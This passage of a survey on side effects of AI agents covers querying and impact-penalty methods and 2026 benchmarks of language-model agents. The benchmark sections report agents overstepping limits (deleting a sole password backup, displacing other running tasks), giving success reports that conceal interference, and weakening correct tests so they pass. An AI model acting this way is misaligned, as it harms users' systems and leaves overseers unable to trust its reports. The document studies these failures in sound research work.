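If the agent asks about the carpet, the worst case is the third row, where it loses 10 and could have lost only 3, a regret of 7. If it asks about the door, the worst case is the second row, with a regret of 8, so it asks about the carpet.

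An agent that considered only the worst possible penalty could not choose between the questions, because it might incur a penalty of 10 after either one. Regret does not count the case where the principal forbids both changes, since no question would have helped. The 2012 paper *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* compared the two criteria on a related problem, in which a program asks a person about their rewards. Plans chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the best achievable result than plans chosen by worst-case value.

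Minimax regret also does not account for how likely each answer is. If the principal would allow a dirty carpet 10% of the time and an open door 90% of the time, the expected cost is 9.2 after asking about the carpet and 3.7 after asking about the door. The agent needs those probabilities to know that asking about the door is better.

Zhang and colleagues tested their search on a 6×6 grid with ten carpets in random places. The robot preferred walking on carpets, but didn't know which ones it was allowed to dirty. A path along the edge never had carpets, so the robot always had one safe plan to improve on. Over 1,500 trials, the search always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, as did an exhaustive search, which became far slower as $k$ grew. A greedy method, which added features to the question step by step, did well for small $k$ but fell behind as $k$ grew. The search's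 advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered. When the robot could ask about nearly everything, even random questions were good.

These trials measured the quality of the questions, assuming the principal answers correctly. They don't show how people respond to being asked about four carpets at once.

### "Yes, if you put it back"

In the basic model, the agent can't open a door classed as locked even for a moment, because the constraint applies to every state it passes through. Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* imposes the same requirement. A principal who is happy for the agent to use a door but doesn't want it left open can't say so. They can only call the door free and risk finding it open, or call it locked and prevent the agent from using it.

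Zhang and colleagues briefly describe an extension that adds *revertible* features, which may change during the task but must return to their starting values by the end, as in Weld and Etzioni's *restore*. The agent can then ask whether it may open the door if it closes it afterwards, as well as whether it may leave the door open.

In the same example, suppose closing the door raises the cost of plan B from 3 to 4, and the agent may ask two questions. If it asks only whether it may leave the door open and the answer is "no", it still doesn't know whether it may open the door and close it again, so it has to stay out.

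| The agent asks about | Worst case | Cost | Cost with the best other pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carpet, and opening the door if it closes it again | Carpet forbidden, door may stay open | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The carpet, and leaving the door open | Carpet forbidden, door must be closed again | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Both questions about the door | Carpet allowed, door locked | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The agent should ask about the first pair. If the principal then forbids side effects on the carpet but allows them on the door, the agent closes the door without asking whether it has to.

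Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. With the greedy method, the agent asked two questions about the door, seeking permission to leave it open. With minimax regret, it asked one about the door and one about the carpet, because closing the door took only one extra step. When a side effect takes little effort to offset, the agent can plan to offset it and save its questions for something that would take more effort.

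They also suggest simplifying large problems by treating a feature as revertible even if the principal would sometimes accept leaving it changed. This is a sensible default for instrumental effects, but not for task effects that nobody mentioned. If a robot making tea treats the cup's position as revertible, it has to put the full cup back in the cupboard. The model avoids this problem only when the agent knows from the request that a feature is free to change.

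The agent may also reverse a side effect too late. If a feature only has to revert by the end of the task, the agent can leave the front door open for the whole trip to the shop and close it when it returns. The principal may want to say "close it behind you", or that inner doors can stay open while the outer ones are shut. Zhang and colleagues allow for such conditions in principle, but each one adds combinations to check. In the worst case, the program must check as many combinations as there are states of the world.

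### When the agent knows no safe plan

The 2018 method improves on a plan the agent already knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider an agent that has no such plan. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the principal. It knows the probability that each feature is free and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

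In their example, two routes lead to the goal. Both cross feature 1, and one also crosses feature 2 while the other crosses feature 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and the others with probability 0.6. An agent that tries to confirm the most promising route starts with feature 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average. It does better to start with feature 1, because a "no" rules out both routes at once:

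$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7$$

Finding the best sequence of questions is too slow in large problems, so Zhang and colleagues score each feature by how much progress they expect from asking about it. A "yes" can remove obstacles to a safe plan, and a "no" can eliminate routes. In the example, one obstacle is that feature 1 is locked, and the other is that features 2 and 3 are both locked. The score adds the expected share of obstacles removed to the expected share of routes eliminated. For feature 1 it is $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{2} = 0.75$, and for each of the others it is $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$.

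They ran 200 trials for each setting on 6×6 grids with up to 14 carpets. Choosing questions by this score, or by a slower variant that also estimates whether a safe plan exists, took almost as few questions as the best possible sequence. With 14 carpets, computing the best sequence took about 41 seconds per question. The simpler rules usually did worse, although some were competitive when nearly all features were likely to be free or nearly all were likely to be locked.

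Both methods assume that a feature changes only when the robot changes it, and that permission to change one feature gives no information about another. The first assumption excludes cases such as a vase on a moving belt or wind from an open door. Under the second, a robot with permission to dirty one carpet learns nothing about whether it may dirty an identical carpet beside it.

### Learning what a side effect costs

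An agent that refuses every unapproved change may refuse tasks that the principal wanted done anyway. If an agent has to cross a rug to deliver a box, most people would accept some dirt on the rug. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, let an agent learn a separate penalty for side effects and reduce it as far as it can without doing the task much worse. They developed the method further in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

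The agent has two objectives in a fixed order. The first is the task, and the second is to avoid side effects. A number δ, called the *slack*, limits how much of the task's value the agent may give up for the second objective. If $V^*(s_0)$ is the best expected task reward from the starting state and $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the reward under the chosen policy $\pi$, the agent must keep

$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \leq \delta$$

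With slack, the principal only has to decide how much delay is acceptable, without weighing it against a dirty rug. If pushing the box across the rug takes 10 minutes and going around takes 12, a slack of 2 minutes is enough to keep the rug clean. Once the program knows which actions cause side effects, it can calculate this slack by solving the task with and without those actions and taking the difference. If the task is impossible without those actions, the principal has to choose the slack.

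The agent uses all its slack, even for a small benefit. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where the agent gives up another 25% of the task's value to remove a remaining side-effect penalty of only 3 units. Their method includes no test of whether that is worthwhile.

To learn the cost of side effects, the agent collects feedback on particular actions in particular states and trains a statistical model to predict the cost of the rest. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback:

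| Feedback | What the agent learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | The exact cost of a randomly chosen action | People can rarely give exact costs |
| Strict approval | Whether an action has any bad side effect | Can't tell mild effects from severe ones |
| Lenient approval | Whether an action has a severe side effect | Misses mild effects |
| Corrections | What to do instead of an unacceptable action | Someone has to watch constantly |
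| Demonstrations | Where its plan differs from a person's | Treats harmless differences as side effects |
| Exploration | The cost of actions it tries itself | May be unsafe outside a simulator |

They tested these kinds of feedback in two simulated worlds on 15×15 grids. In one, a robot pushed a box and could dirty rugs, and in the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. A severe side effect carried a penalty of 10 and a mild one 5. Corrections needed the fewest examples. Random questions and strict approval reduced side effects substantially after 500 questions, while demonstrations did not always help. Strict approval was less useful when the robot could not avoid every side effect, because the robot couldn't choose the milder one.

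Five hundred questions is a lot for such a small problem, because the harm from pushing the box depended only on the surface underneath it, which a person could have explained in a sentence. The robot also needs to perceive the relevant difference. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface from the robot's description of the world, it learned less well, because the same action seemed acceptable at some times and not at others.

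These tests provide no evidence about offsetting, because the agent could not reverse any of the side effects in them. In principle, feedback on actions could handle both opening examples. A person could disapprove of walking away from an open door and of putting a rescued vase back on the belt. The agent would then close the door and leave the vase off the belt, without having to classify either effect as instrumental or part of the task.

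The program's rule for staying within the slack makes this harder. It allows an action only if its expected task reward is within $(1-\gamma)\delta$ of the best action's. This spreads the slack evenly over many steps, whereas closing a door lowers the agent's expected reward all at once. In the earlier errand, where the agent gets 1 point for reaching the shop and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent standing outside the open door expects 0.9 if it walks on and 0.81 if it closes the door first. The rule permits this loss of 0.09 only if δ is at least 0.9, which is more than the expected reward of the whole trip.

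### What users will put up with

The slack depends on what users tolerate. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that users may accept a system's side effects once they learn that it can't avoid them. The paper argues that in such a case the system's values don't conflict with the user's, even though the side effects still occur.

Users can also help by changing the surroundings. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, let a person make small changes, such as moving a table or removing a rug, before the agent acts. The person chooses the change with the highest value of

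$$\text{reduction in side-effect cost} - \text{cost of making the change}$$

and keeps it only if the agent can still do its task. This can eliminate side effects that were unavoidable in the original surroundings. If the agent often leaves the front door open, fitting a spring once may be easier than teaching the agent to close the door.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also ran experiments with human subjects to find out whether users would take this trouble. Saisubramanian and colleagues later summarized such studies as showing that users are generally willing to make minor changes. This supports the idea that people will share the work of preventing mild side effects. But asking people about a known side effect can't show how they would react to one they hadn't expected, or whether they would rather have the agent clean up afterwards.

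### Counting the effects on other people

An agent that can't ask the principal can still consider whom its actions would inconvenience. Relative reachability and attainable utility preserve the agent's own abilities, which may differ from people's. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't.

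Klassen and colleagues work in classical planning, as Weld and Etzioni did. They assume that the agent carries out its plan first and that someone else then acts in the same place, like housemates taking turns in a kitchen. The designer supplies a list $H$ of goals that others might have, each paired with the individual $i$ who might pursue it. Every goal on the list has to be achievable at the start. If the agent's plan $\pi$ leaves the world in state $s_\pi$, the plan's score is

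$$\sum_{(G,\, i) \in H} w(G, i) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ from } s_\pi\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is a weight. If all weights are 1, the score is the number of goals that the plan has made impossible. If each weight is the probability that the next individual will have that goal, the score is the probability that the plan has made the next individual's goal impossible.

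In their main example, a truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it blocks all three goals and scores 3. But the truck can also clean up to three squares. If it chooses the right route and cleans the right squares, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, for a score of 1.

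The truck offsets its own side effects but can't offset all of them. It uses the score to choose which oil to clean up, based on who needs to get past. None of the penalties in earlier sections used information about other individuals in this way.

An ordinary planning program minimizes the cost of a plan, so Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem to make blocked goals cost something:

1. The program plans the truck's actions until the truck reaches the factory, and then saves a copy of the resulting world.
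2. It takes the first goal on the list and lets that animal try to reach it from the saved state.
3. If the animal succeeds, the program marks the goal as reached, at no cost. It may also mark the goal as failed and pay the goal's weight.
4. It restores the saved copy and repeats the process for the next goal.

The plan is complete when every goal has a mark. Only failures carry a penalty, so the complete plan with the lowest penalty begins with the truck actions that block the least. The truck carries out only this first part, since the animals' moves are there just for the calculation.

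Klassen and colleagues compared this with a plan that changes as few facts about the world as possible, and with one that preserves the animals' existing routes:

| What the truck's plan minimizes | Facts changed | Goals blocked | Existing routes blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked routes | – | – | 1 | 6.5 s |
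| Blocked goals | – | 1 | – | 38.0 s |

Changing fewer facts didn't help any of the animals. In one of the other eleven test problems, the plan that changed fewer facts (two instead of six) blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Minimizing blocked goals left every goal achievable in all eleven. These were small problems with no more than eight listed goals, and Klassen and colleagues present them as a proof of concept.

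The basic score would penalize an open front door too little, because a resident can close the door and so isn't prevented from doing anything. Klassen and colleagues mention a variant that also counts how much harder a goal becomes, which would include the resident's extra trip to the door. The basic score works better for the rescued vase. If someone might want to put flowers in it, a plan that ends with the vase broken blocks that goal.

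In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning. They argue that an agent has to consider effects on others explicitly, and tested in grid worlds a general version of the earlier rewards for preserving abilities. The same group pursued this in *Be Considerate* (2021). *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) takes an approach similar to the empathy reward of Tong and colleagues. The agent projects some of its own rewards onto others, which works only to the extent that they resemble it.

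Other people's interests are an imperfect substitute for the principal's wishes. A principal who asks an agent to lock the shed wants to keep certain people out, and a farmer may be glad if the raccoon can't reach the fountain. The designer can give the goals of those people and the raccoon no weight, but has to know about them first. Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent protecting a list of goals could disrupt goals that aren't on the list more than it otherwise would. They add that someone could reverse the method to restrict others on purpose.

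### The price of a question

None of the querying methods above compares the cost of an interruption with its benefit. Zhang and colleagues either fix the number of features to ask about in advance or try to ask as few questions as possible. In the carpet example, suppose the agent can't use the door and thinks there is an even chance that the principal will allow a dirty carpet. Asking reduces the expected cost from 10 to $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$, so the agent should ask only if the interruption costs the principal less than 4. Similarly, if the agent can offset the side effect of opening the door by closing it at a cost of 1, it shouldn't ask whether it can leave the door open when asking costs more than 1.

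In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the agent looks for the situations where feedback would be most informative, then chooses which kind to request by considering how much effort each kind takes and how likely the person is to provide it. In four simulated settings, this reduced both avoidable and unavoidable side effects with relatively little feedback.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the principal knows which features they want unchanged, but they also observe that people wrongly expect agents to have common sense about things like cats and open doors. Someone asked "May I open this door?" may say yes without thinking of the cat. The agent would get a more reliable answer by asking, "If I leave this door open, the cat may get out. Should I close it behind me?" To ask this, the agent has to predict the consequence itself, leaving the principal only to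 judge it.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, warn that as programs learn more detailed models of the world from data, people will more often give them goals that overlook ways a plan can change it. But they add that a detailed model may also let a program recognize side effects its users never thought of. The program could then ask about those, though not about anything missing from its model.

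## Tests of language-model agents on unrequested effects, 2023–2026

Language models learn from text, much of it about what people do and what annoys them. An agent built on one therefore starts with some idea that people close doors behind them and don't want the cat to get out, even if no designer specified this. It takes instructions in words and acts by running commands or using tools such as an email program. Usually nothing computes an impact penalty while it acts. Whether it reverses a change, leaves it or asks depends mostly on what it learned in training about people's wishes, on the wording of the request, and on the *harness*, the program that gives the model its instructions and carries out its commands.

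Training may give a language-model agent a version of the implied terms that a human worker reads into a contract. Researchers have tested how well agents apply these terms since at least 2023, when ToolEmu used a language model to simulate the agent's tools. ToolEmu also used a language model as the judge, according to the comparison of earlier tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026). The main 2026 tests mostly use fixed programs to check what the agent changed.

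### A library upgrade with four side effects

Suppose a programmer tells an agent, "Upgrade the date library in the booking program to version 3." A library is ready-made code that other programs use. The agent stops the booking service, which is using the old files, and writes temporary files while installing the new version. It changes the project's list of library versions to install. Then it runs the tests, and one of another team's tests now fails.

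| Effect | What the agent should do | What supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Booking service stopped | Restore it | The service was running when the agent arrived, and stopping it was only a means |
| Temporary files written | Clean them up | The agent created them, and nobody else has a use for them |
| Version list changed | Keep the change | Without it, the next installation would bring back the old version |
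| Other team's test broken | Report it | The request doesn't settle whether the upgrade matters more than the test |

These answers depend on the setting. If someone had stopped the service before the agent began work, starting it would be interference. The agent should delete only the temporary files it created, so it needs a record of them. Changing one entry in a version list can also change the entries for other libraries. The agent should keep the changes that version 3 requires and reverse the others.

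The broken test is the hardest case. It may expect the old library's behavior and need updating, or the upgrade may have broken something the other team needs, in which case the programmer might want the old version back. Rewriting the test may hide a real fault, and reversing the upgrade cancels the task, so the agent should tell the programmer which test fails and how to go back to the old version.

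An agent can go wrong here at three points. It may never notice the broken test because it ran only the booking program's own tests. It may notice the failure but wrongly conclude that the test is out of date. Or it may correctly conclude that the programmer needs to know, but still leave the failure out of its final message. An evaluation that records only the outcome doesn't show which of these errors occurred.

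### Finished tasks with unrequested changes

Agents often complete a task and damage something else along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 150 harmless-looking programming tasks. For each task, one program checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks for one particular harm. In one task, the agent has to write a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if someone runs it twice. An agent prevented the second addition by emptying the first file, so nothing remained to add.

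| Model | Completed the task | Completed it but caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Chen and colleagues took 200 ordinary tasks and had a language model reword each one slightly, up to five times, until a weaker agent completed it and caused harm. The first attempt succeeded for 16% or 21% of the combinations of task and agent, depending on which model did the rewording, and five attempts succeeded for 64% or 71%. Ordinary work would go wrong less often, because the researchers were searching for tasks that cause trouble, but stronger models did repeat many of the weaker ones' mistakes. Human reviewers checked a sample of 25 of the selected tasks and accepted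 84% as valid.

The harm check covers only the final state of the computer. An agent that loosens a file's permissions and later restores them passes, as does an agent that never changed them. The check therefore can't show whether the agent avoided a side effect or offset it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* instead describes a check on every change the agent makes. Let $W(\tau)$ be the set of changes that the agent makes during a run $\tau$, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ the changes the user has authorized, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ a few bookkeeping changes that the test always allows. The *collateral damage* consists of all the other changes:

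$$\text{CD}(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus \big(A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}\big)$$

In one study, 11 models attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of the tasks. In a typical case, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the company's internal ticket. Agents took this kind of extra step in 11.0% of the runs designed to tempt them to.

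Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. This figure includes runs on 45 ambiguous tasks in which the agent should have asked before doing anything. Those tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. Without them, the figure is 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent that completes a clear task correctly also makes an unauthorized change.

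The list of authorized changes is strict, and people don't always agree with it. Three people reviewed a sample of changes without knowing the program's scores. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and the majority agreed with the program on 72 of those. They reached no majority on some others.

Neither type of check handles the library upgrade well. Suppose only the change to the version list is authorized. A careless agent stops the service and leaves its temporary files behind, making two unauthorized changes. A careful agent also restarts the service and deletes the files, making four, so a count of unauthorized changes ranks it below the careless one. A check of the final state passes the careful agent, but would also pass it if the service had been down all day. A designer could fix the count by authorizing some changes on condition that the agent reverses them, as Zhang and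 colleagues did with their revertible features.

Both checks can miss the broken test. The agent changed only the version list, which it was allowed to change, so the other team's test file is unchanged. Only a check that runs the test will find the problem.

*InfraBench* (2026) tests how well agents repair computer systems, including whether they clean up. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9% of the clean-up checks (189 of 486). All of the clean-up checks came from two tasks. In one, agents almost never removed a marker for the incident, passing 1 of 54 checks. In the other, they passed 188 of 432 checks, which covered leftover packaging and scheduler limits that had drifted from their proper values. The marker and the limits look more like remains of the original fault than by-products of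 the repair, so the low rate may reflect how thoroughly agents finish a job more than whether they undo their own changes.

### What agents infer when nobody states the limits

Agents stay within limits much more reliably when someone writes the limits down. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 scenarios and ran about 7,500 trials with four agent products and six models. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old backup containing the only copy of some passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products deleted the backup.

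Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in whether they include a paragraph stating what the user has authorized. In one comparison, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, overstepped in none of the scenarios with the paragraph and in 17.1% of those without it. Removing the paragraph raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model that Qu and colleagues compared across products. The programmer who wants a library upgraded is unlikely to write such a paragraph, so the lower rates are weak evidence of how an agent would handle that request.

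The harness made an even larger difference. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, while the other three harnesses did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), used scenarios built to provoke overstepping and found it in 19.5% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs.

### Asking which, but not whether

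An agent that can't infer the limits can ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much a request leaves open. They took 69 software release and operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, restarting services and upgrading a library, and wrote 32 versions of each request (2,208 in total), keeping the computer and the correct action the same across versions. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether the consequences would stay contained or reach shared systems.

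The test covered five combinations of model and harness, and each agent could run commands without confirmation. DeepSeek-V4 in the OpenCode harness asked a question in 1.7% of runs, the lowest share, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5%, the highest. In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did too much 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. When runs where the agent did nothing are included, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

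| What varies in the request | How often the agent acts | How often its action is right and stays within bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Action: clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Target: clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Consequences: contained to shared | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but vaguer intentions and wider consequences did not steadily increase how often they asked. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask. For example, if a folder contains two booking programs, the agent can ask which one to upgrade. A warning that customers are using the service raises no such obvious question, so the agent goes ahead.

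This is a serious limitation for side effects, because the useful question is often whether the agent may do something, such as stop the service. The evidence is strongest for a missing target, which had four levels of vagueness, while the consequences had only two. But the agents acted almost equally often at both consequence levels in all five combinations.

The harness also affects whether an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues think this is because the maker's harness offers asking as an explicit option, though they didn't test this separately.

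*Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a smaller experiment on 115 office tasks, in which a rule requiring confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% for three models but lowered the share of tasks they completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. Designers would have to weigh the reduction in unauthorized changes against the drop in completed tasks, as in the earlier calculation of when a question is worth the interruption.

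### When stated preferences do not settle the choice

Before an agent can ask a useful question, it has to recognize that its information doesn't settle the matter. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this ability with questions about rankings. If someone ranks four items A, B, C, D from best to worst, we know they prefer A to B, but we can't tell whether they would rather have A and D together or B and C together.

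GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-source OSS-120B answered both kinds of question. They did much worse when the preferences did not determine an answer, and in several settings they almost never recognized this. When comparing bundles like the ones above, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the most preferred item, even when it held only that item and the other held 20. Few of their answers mentioned that this choice rested on an assumption.

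In Hosseini and colleagues' tests on rankings and matching problems, models were best at noticing a gap when an item was missing from a list. They were worst when nothing was missing and they had to work out that no answer followed. The broken test resembles the harder case, though only by analogy, because the study did not test actions with side effects. The programmer wants the new library and presumably also wants other teams' tests to pass, but those wishes don't determine which should give way. An agent that treats the explicit request as the top preference might finish the upgrade without mentioning the conflict.

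Offering "not enough information" as an option often helped, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose it for some answerable questions. When the models had to combine several stated comparisons, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B also gave up too early and answered that two items couldn't be compared. An agent with this fault would ask the programmer about things the request had already settled, such as whether to keep the new entry in the version list.

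### Noticing a conflict and going ahead anyway

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where agents go wrong. In its tests, each agent receives a task that needs something another running task is already using. One agent has to train a model on a graphics processor that a live service is using, and another has to book a meeting room that a team has reserved. The agent can shut down or displace the other task but does not have permission to. It should look for a way to do both tasks and, if it finds none, explain the conflict and let the user decide.

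Xie and colleagues ran 17 models in three harnesses on 268 such cases. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other task failed, as scored by fixed programs. A language model then read the full record of each run to judge whether the agent had noticed the conflict and whether it had interfered on purpose. The researchers checked 50 of the judgements about interference and found 98% correct.

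Agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they interfered anyway. They also interfered in 36.1% of the runs where they had not explicitly recognized it. For every 100 runs, this works out at roughly:

| | Interfered | Did not interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the conflict | 44 | 20 |
| Did not explicitly recognize it | 13 | 23 |

So more than three quarters of the interference came from agents that had noticed the problem. Better detection of side effects would have prevented little of that interference. Every test case included a conflict by design, so these figures don't estimate how often agents displace other work in practice.

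It is harder to tell whether the agents misjudged the conflict or judged it correctly and acted against that judgement. Some of their remarks suggest they misjudged it. For example, one agent deleted a lock file that another process was using and described this as clearing it. In the experiments with added instructions, one sentence asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points, to 49.9%, but hardly changed how often agents recognized the conflict. The sentence must therefore have affected what agents did after noticing the conflict. It could have changed their view of what the user would accept, or made them more willing to act on a view they already held.

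Even when agents mentioned the conflict at some point, they interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of runs and stopped to let the user decide in 19.4%. Of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, 31.9% ended with a message that reported success but mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. They call this "deceptive concealment", but an agent could also omit these facts because it considers them unimportant, which would mislead the programmer about the broken test just as much.

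In one run, GLM-5.3 paused another task's processes, used the computing power this freed, and then resumed them. This resembles stopping and restarting the booking service. Under Krakovna's rule, the agent was right to resume the processes, because the pause was an instrumental effect it no longer needed. Xie and colleagues describe the run as interference because the other task depended on those processes, and they suggest that an action can be easier to justify when it appears reversible.

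Both descriptions are reasonable. Resuming the processes limits the harm, but it doesn't show that the owner would have accepted the interruption. Weld and Etzioni's distinction between *restore* and *dont-disturb* applies here. If the booking service is a test copy that only the programmer uses, the agent can stop it and start it again. If customers are using it, the agent should ask first or find a way to upgrade the library without stopping the service.

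### Preferences remembered from another setting

Many agents now keep notes between sessions, which could spare the principal from repeating a preference such as "always restart the service afterwards". But an agent also has to remember where a preference applies, and two studies from 2026 show that agents often get this wrong.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small programming chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a much riskier task, in which the agent should have asked the user or run a check before an irreversible action.

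Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs when there was no note. With a note, Sonnet acted without the check in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The effect was as strong in everyday tasks as in programming, although all the notes came from programming.

Liang and colleagues separate two sources of the error. The agent may write a note that is broader than what the user said, or it may apply an accurate record too broadly. In a review of 599 notes, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given. Agents given the original conversation instead of a note still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs, so more accurate notes would solve only part of the problem.

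Another of their experiments bears directly on the broken test. Agents first repaired tests that were out of date because the program, which was correct, had been changed on purpose, and they wrote notes on the procedure. They then met 50 cases in which the test was right and the program had a fault, such as an access check that let in people it should have kept out. The notes led agents to weaken correct tests so that they no longer caught these faults. An agent with such a note could treat the other team's failing test as another one to update. It would have noticed the side effect but misjudged it, and the programmer would see only passing tests.

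Agents can also apply a user's personal preferences to work tasks where they don't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models facts about a user's personal habits, then a professional task to which those habits were irrelevant. For instance, an agent told that a user skims novels should still run a thorough check before merging a large product catalog. With such memories, 38% to 83% of the important settings changed for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

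Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios to make the effect as large as possible, so these rates describe bad cases. When they swapped in memories written for a different scenario, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4, so the effect did not depend entirely on matching the memories to the scenario. One group of memories, describing people who are relaxed about risk, could lead an agent to skip preparations for undoing a change. If this happened during the library upgrade, the programmer might have no easy way to restore the old version when the other team complained.

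Neither study tested whether agents wrongly offset an effect or wrongly left one in place. They do show that an agent that remembers the principal's answer to "May I leave this as it is?" would also need to record where the principal gave it, and that even that might not be enough.

### Applying an impact penalty to a language-model agent

None of these studies used relative reachability, attainable utility or another impact penalty to guide an agent. Xie and colleagues cite Krakovna and Turner but test only instructions as remedies. When they asked agents not to affect existing work, the instruction closest to a penalty, agents still interfered deliberately in about half of all runs. Ji and colleagues propose training agents to ask when a request is unclear and to take more care with irreversible or far-reaching actions, but they haven't tested this.

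The older penalties are hard to apply to language-model agents. Even one computer has far too many states for a program to calculate relative reachability exactly. A language-model agent also doesn't normally choose each command by calculating a score, so there is no score to subtract a penalty from. A designer would have to use the penalty during training or to screen the commands the agent proposes.

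These tests do suggest a simpler measure. Because they run each task in an isolated copy of a computer, a designer could keep a second copy in which the agent does nothing. That copy would provide the initial inaction baseline. Xie and colleagues already use a program that checks whether the other task is still healthy. With a list of such checks, each with a weight $w_j$, the deviation could be

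$$d = \sum_j w_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{check } j \text{ passes in the idle copy and fails in the agent's copy}\big]$$

This is close to Klassen and colleagues' score for blocked goals. For the library upgrade, suppose one check tests whether the booking service responds and another runs the other team's test, each with a weight of 1. If the agent leaves the service stopped, $d$ is 2, and restarting the service reduces it to 1. The new entry in the version list and the temporary files don't add to $d$ by themselves, because no check covers them. The agent would therefore have no reason to delete the files unless they filled the disk.

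The agent could reduce $d$ to 0 by going back to the old library. If it had already received its reward for the upgrade, it would gain by doing so, as the agent in the conveyor-belt example gained by putting the vase back. It could also rewrite the failing test, unless the designer ran a saved copy of the original. The penalty gives the agent a reason to restart the service, but the programmer still has to choose between the upgrade and the other team's test.

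## Written rules for agents and reports from their use, 2025–2026

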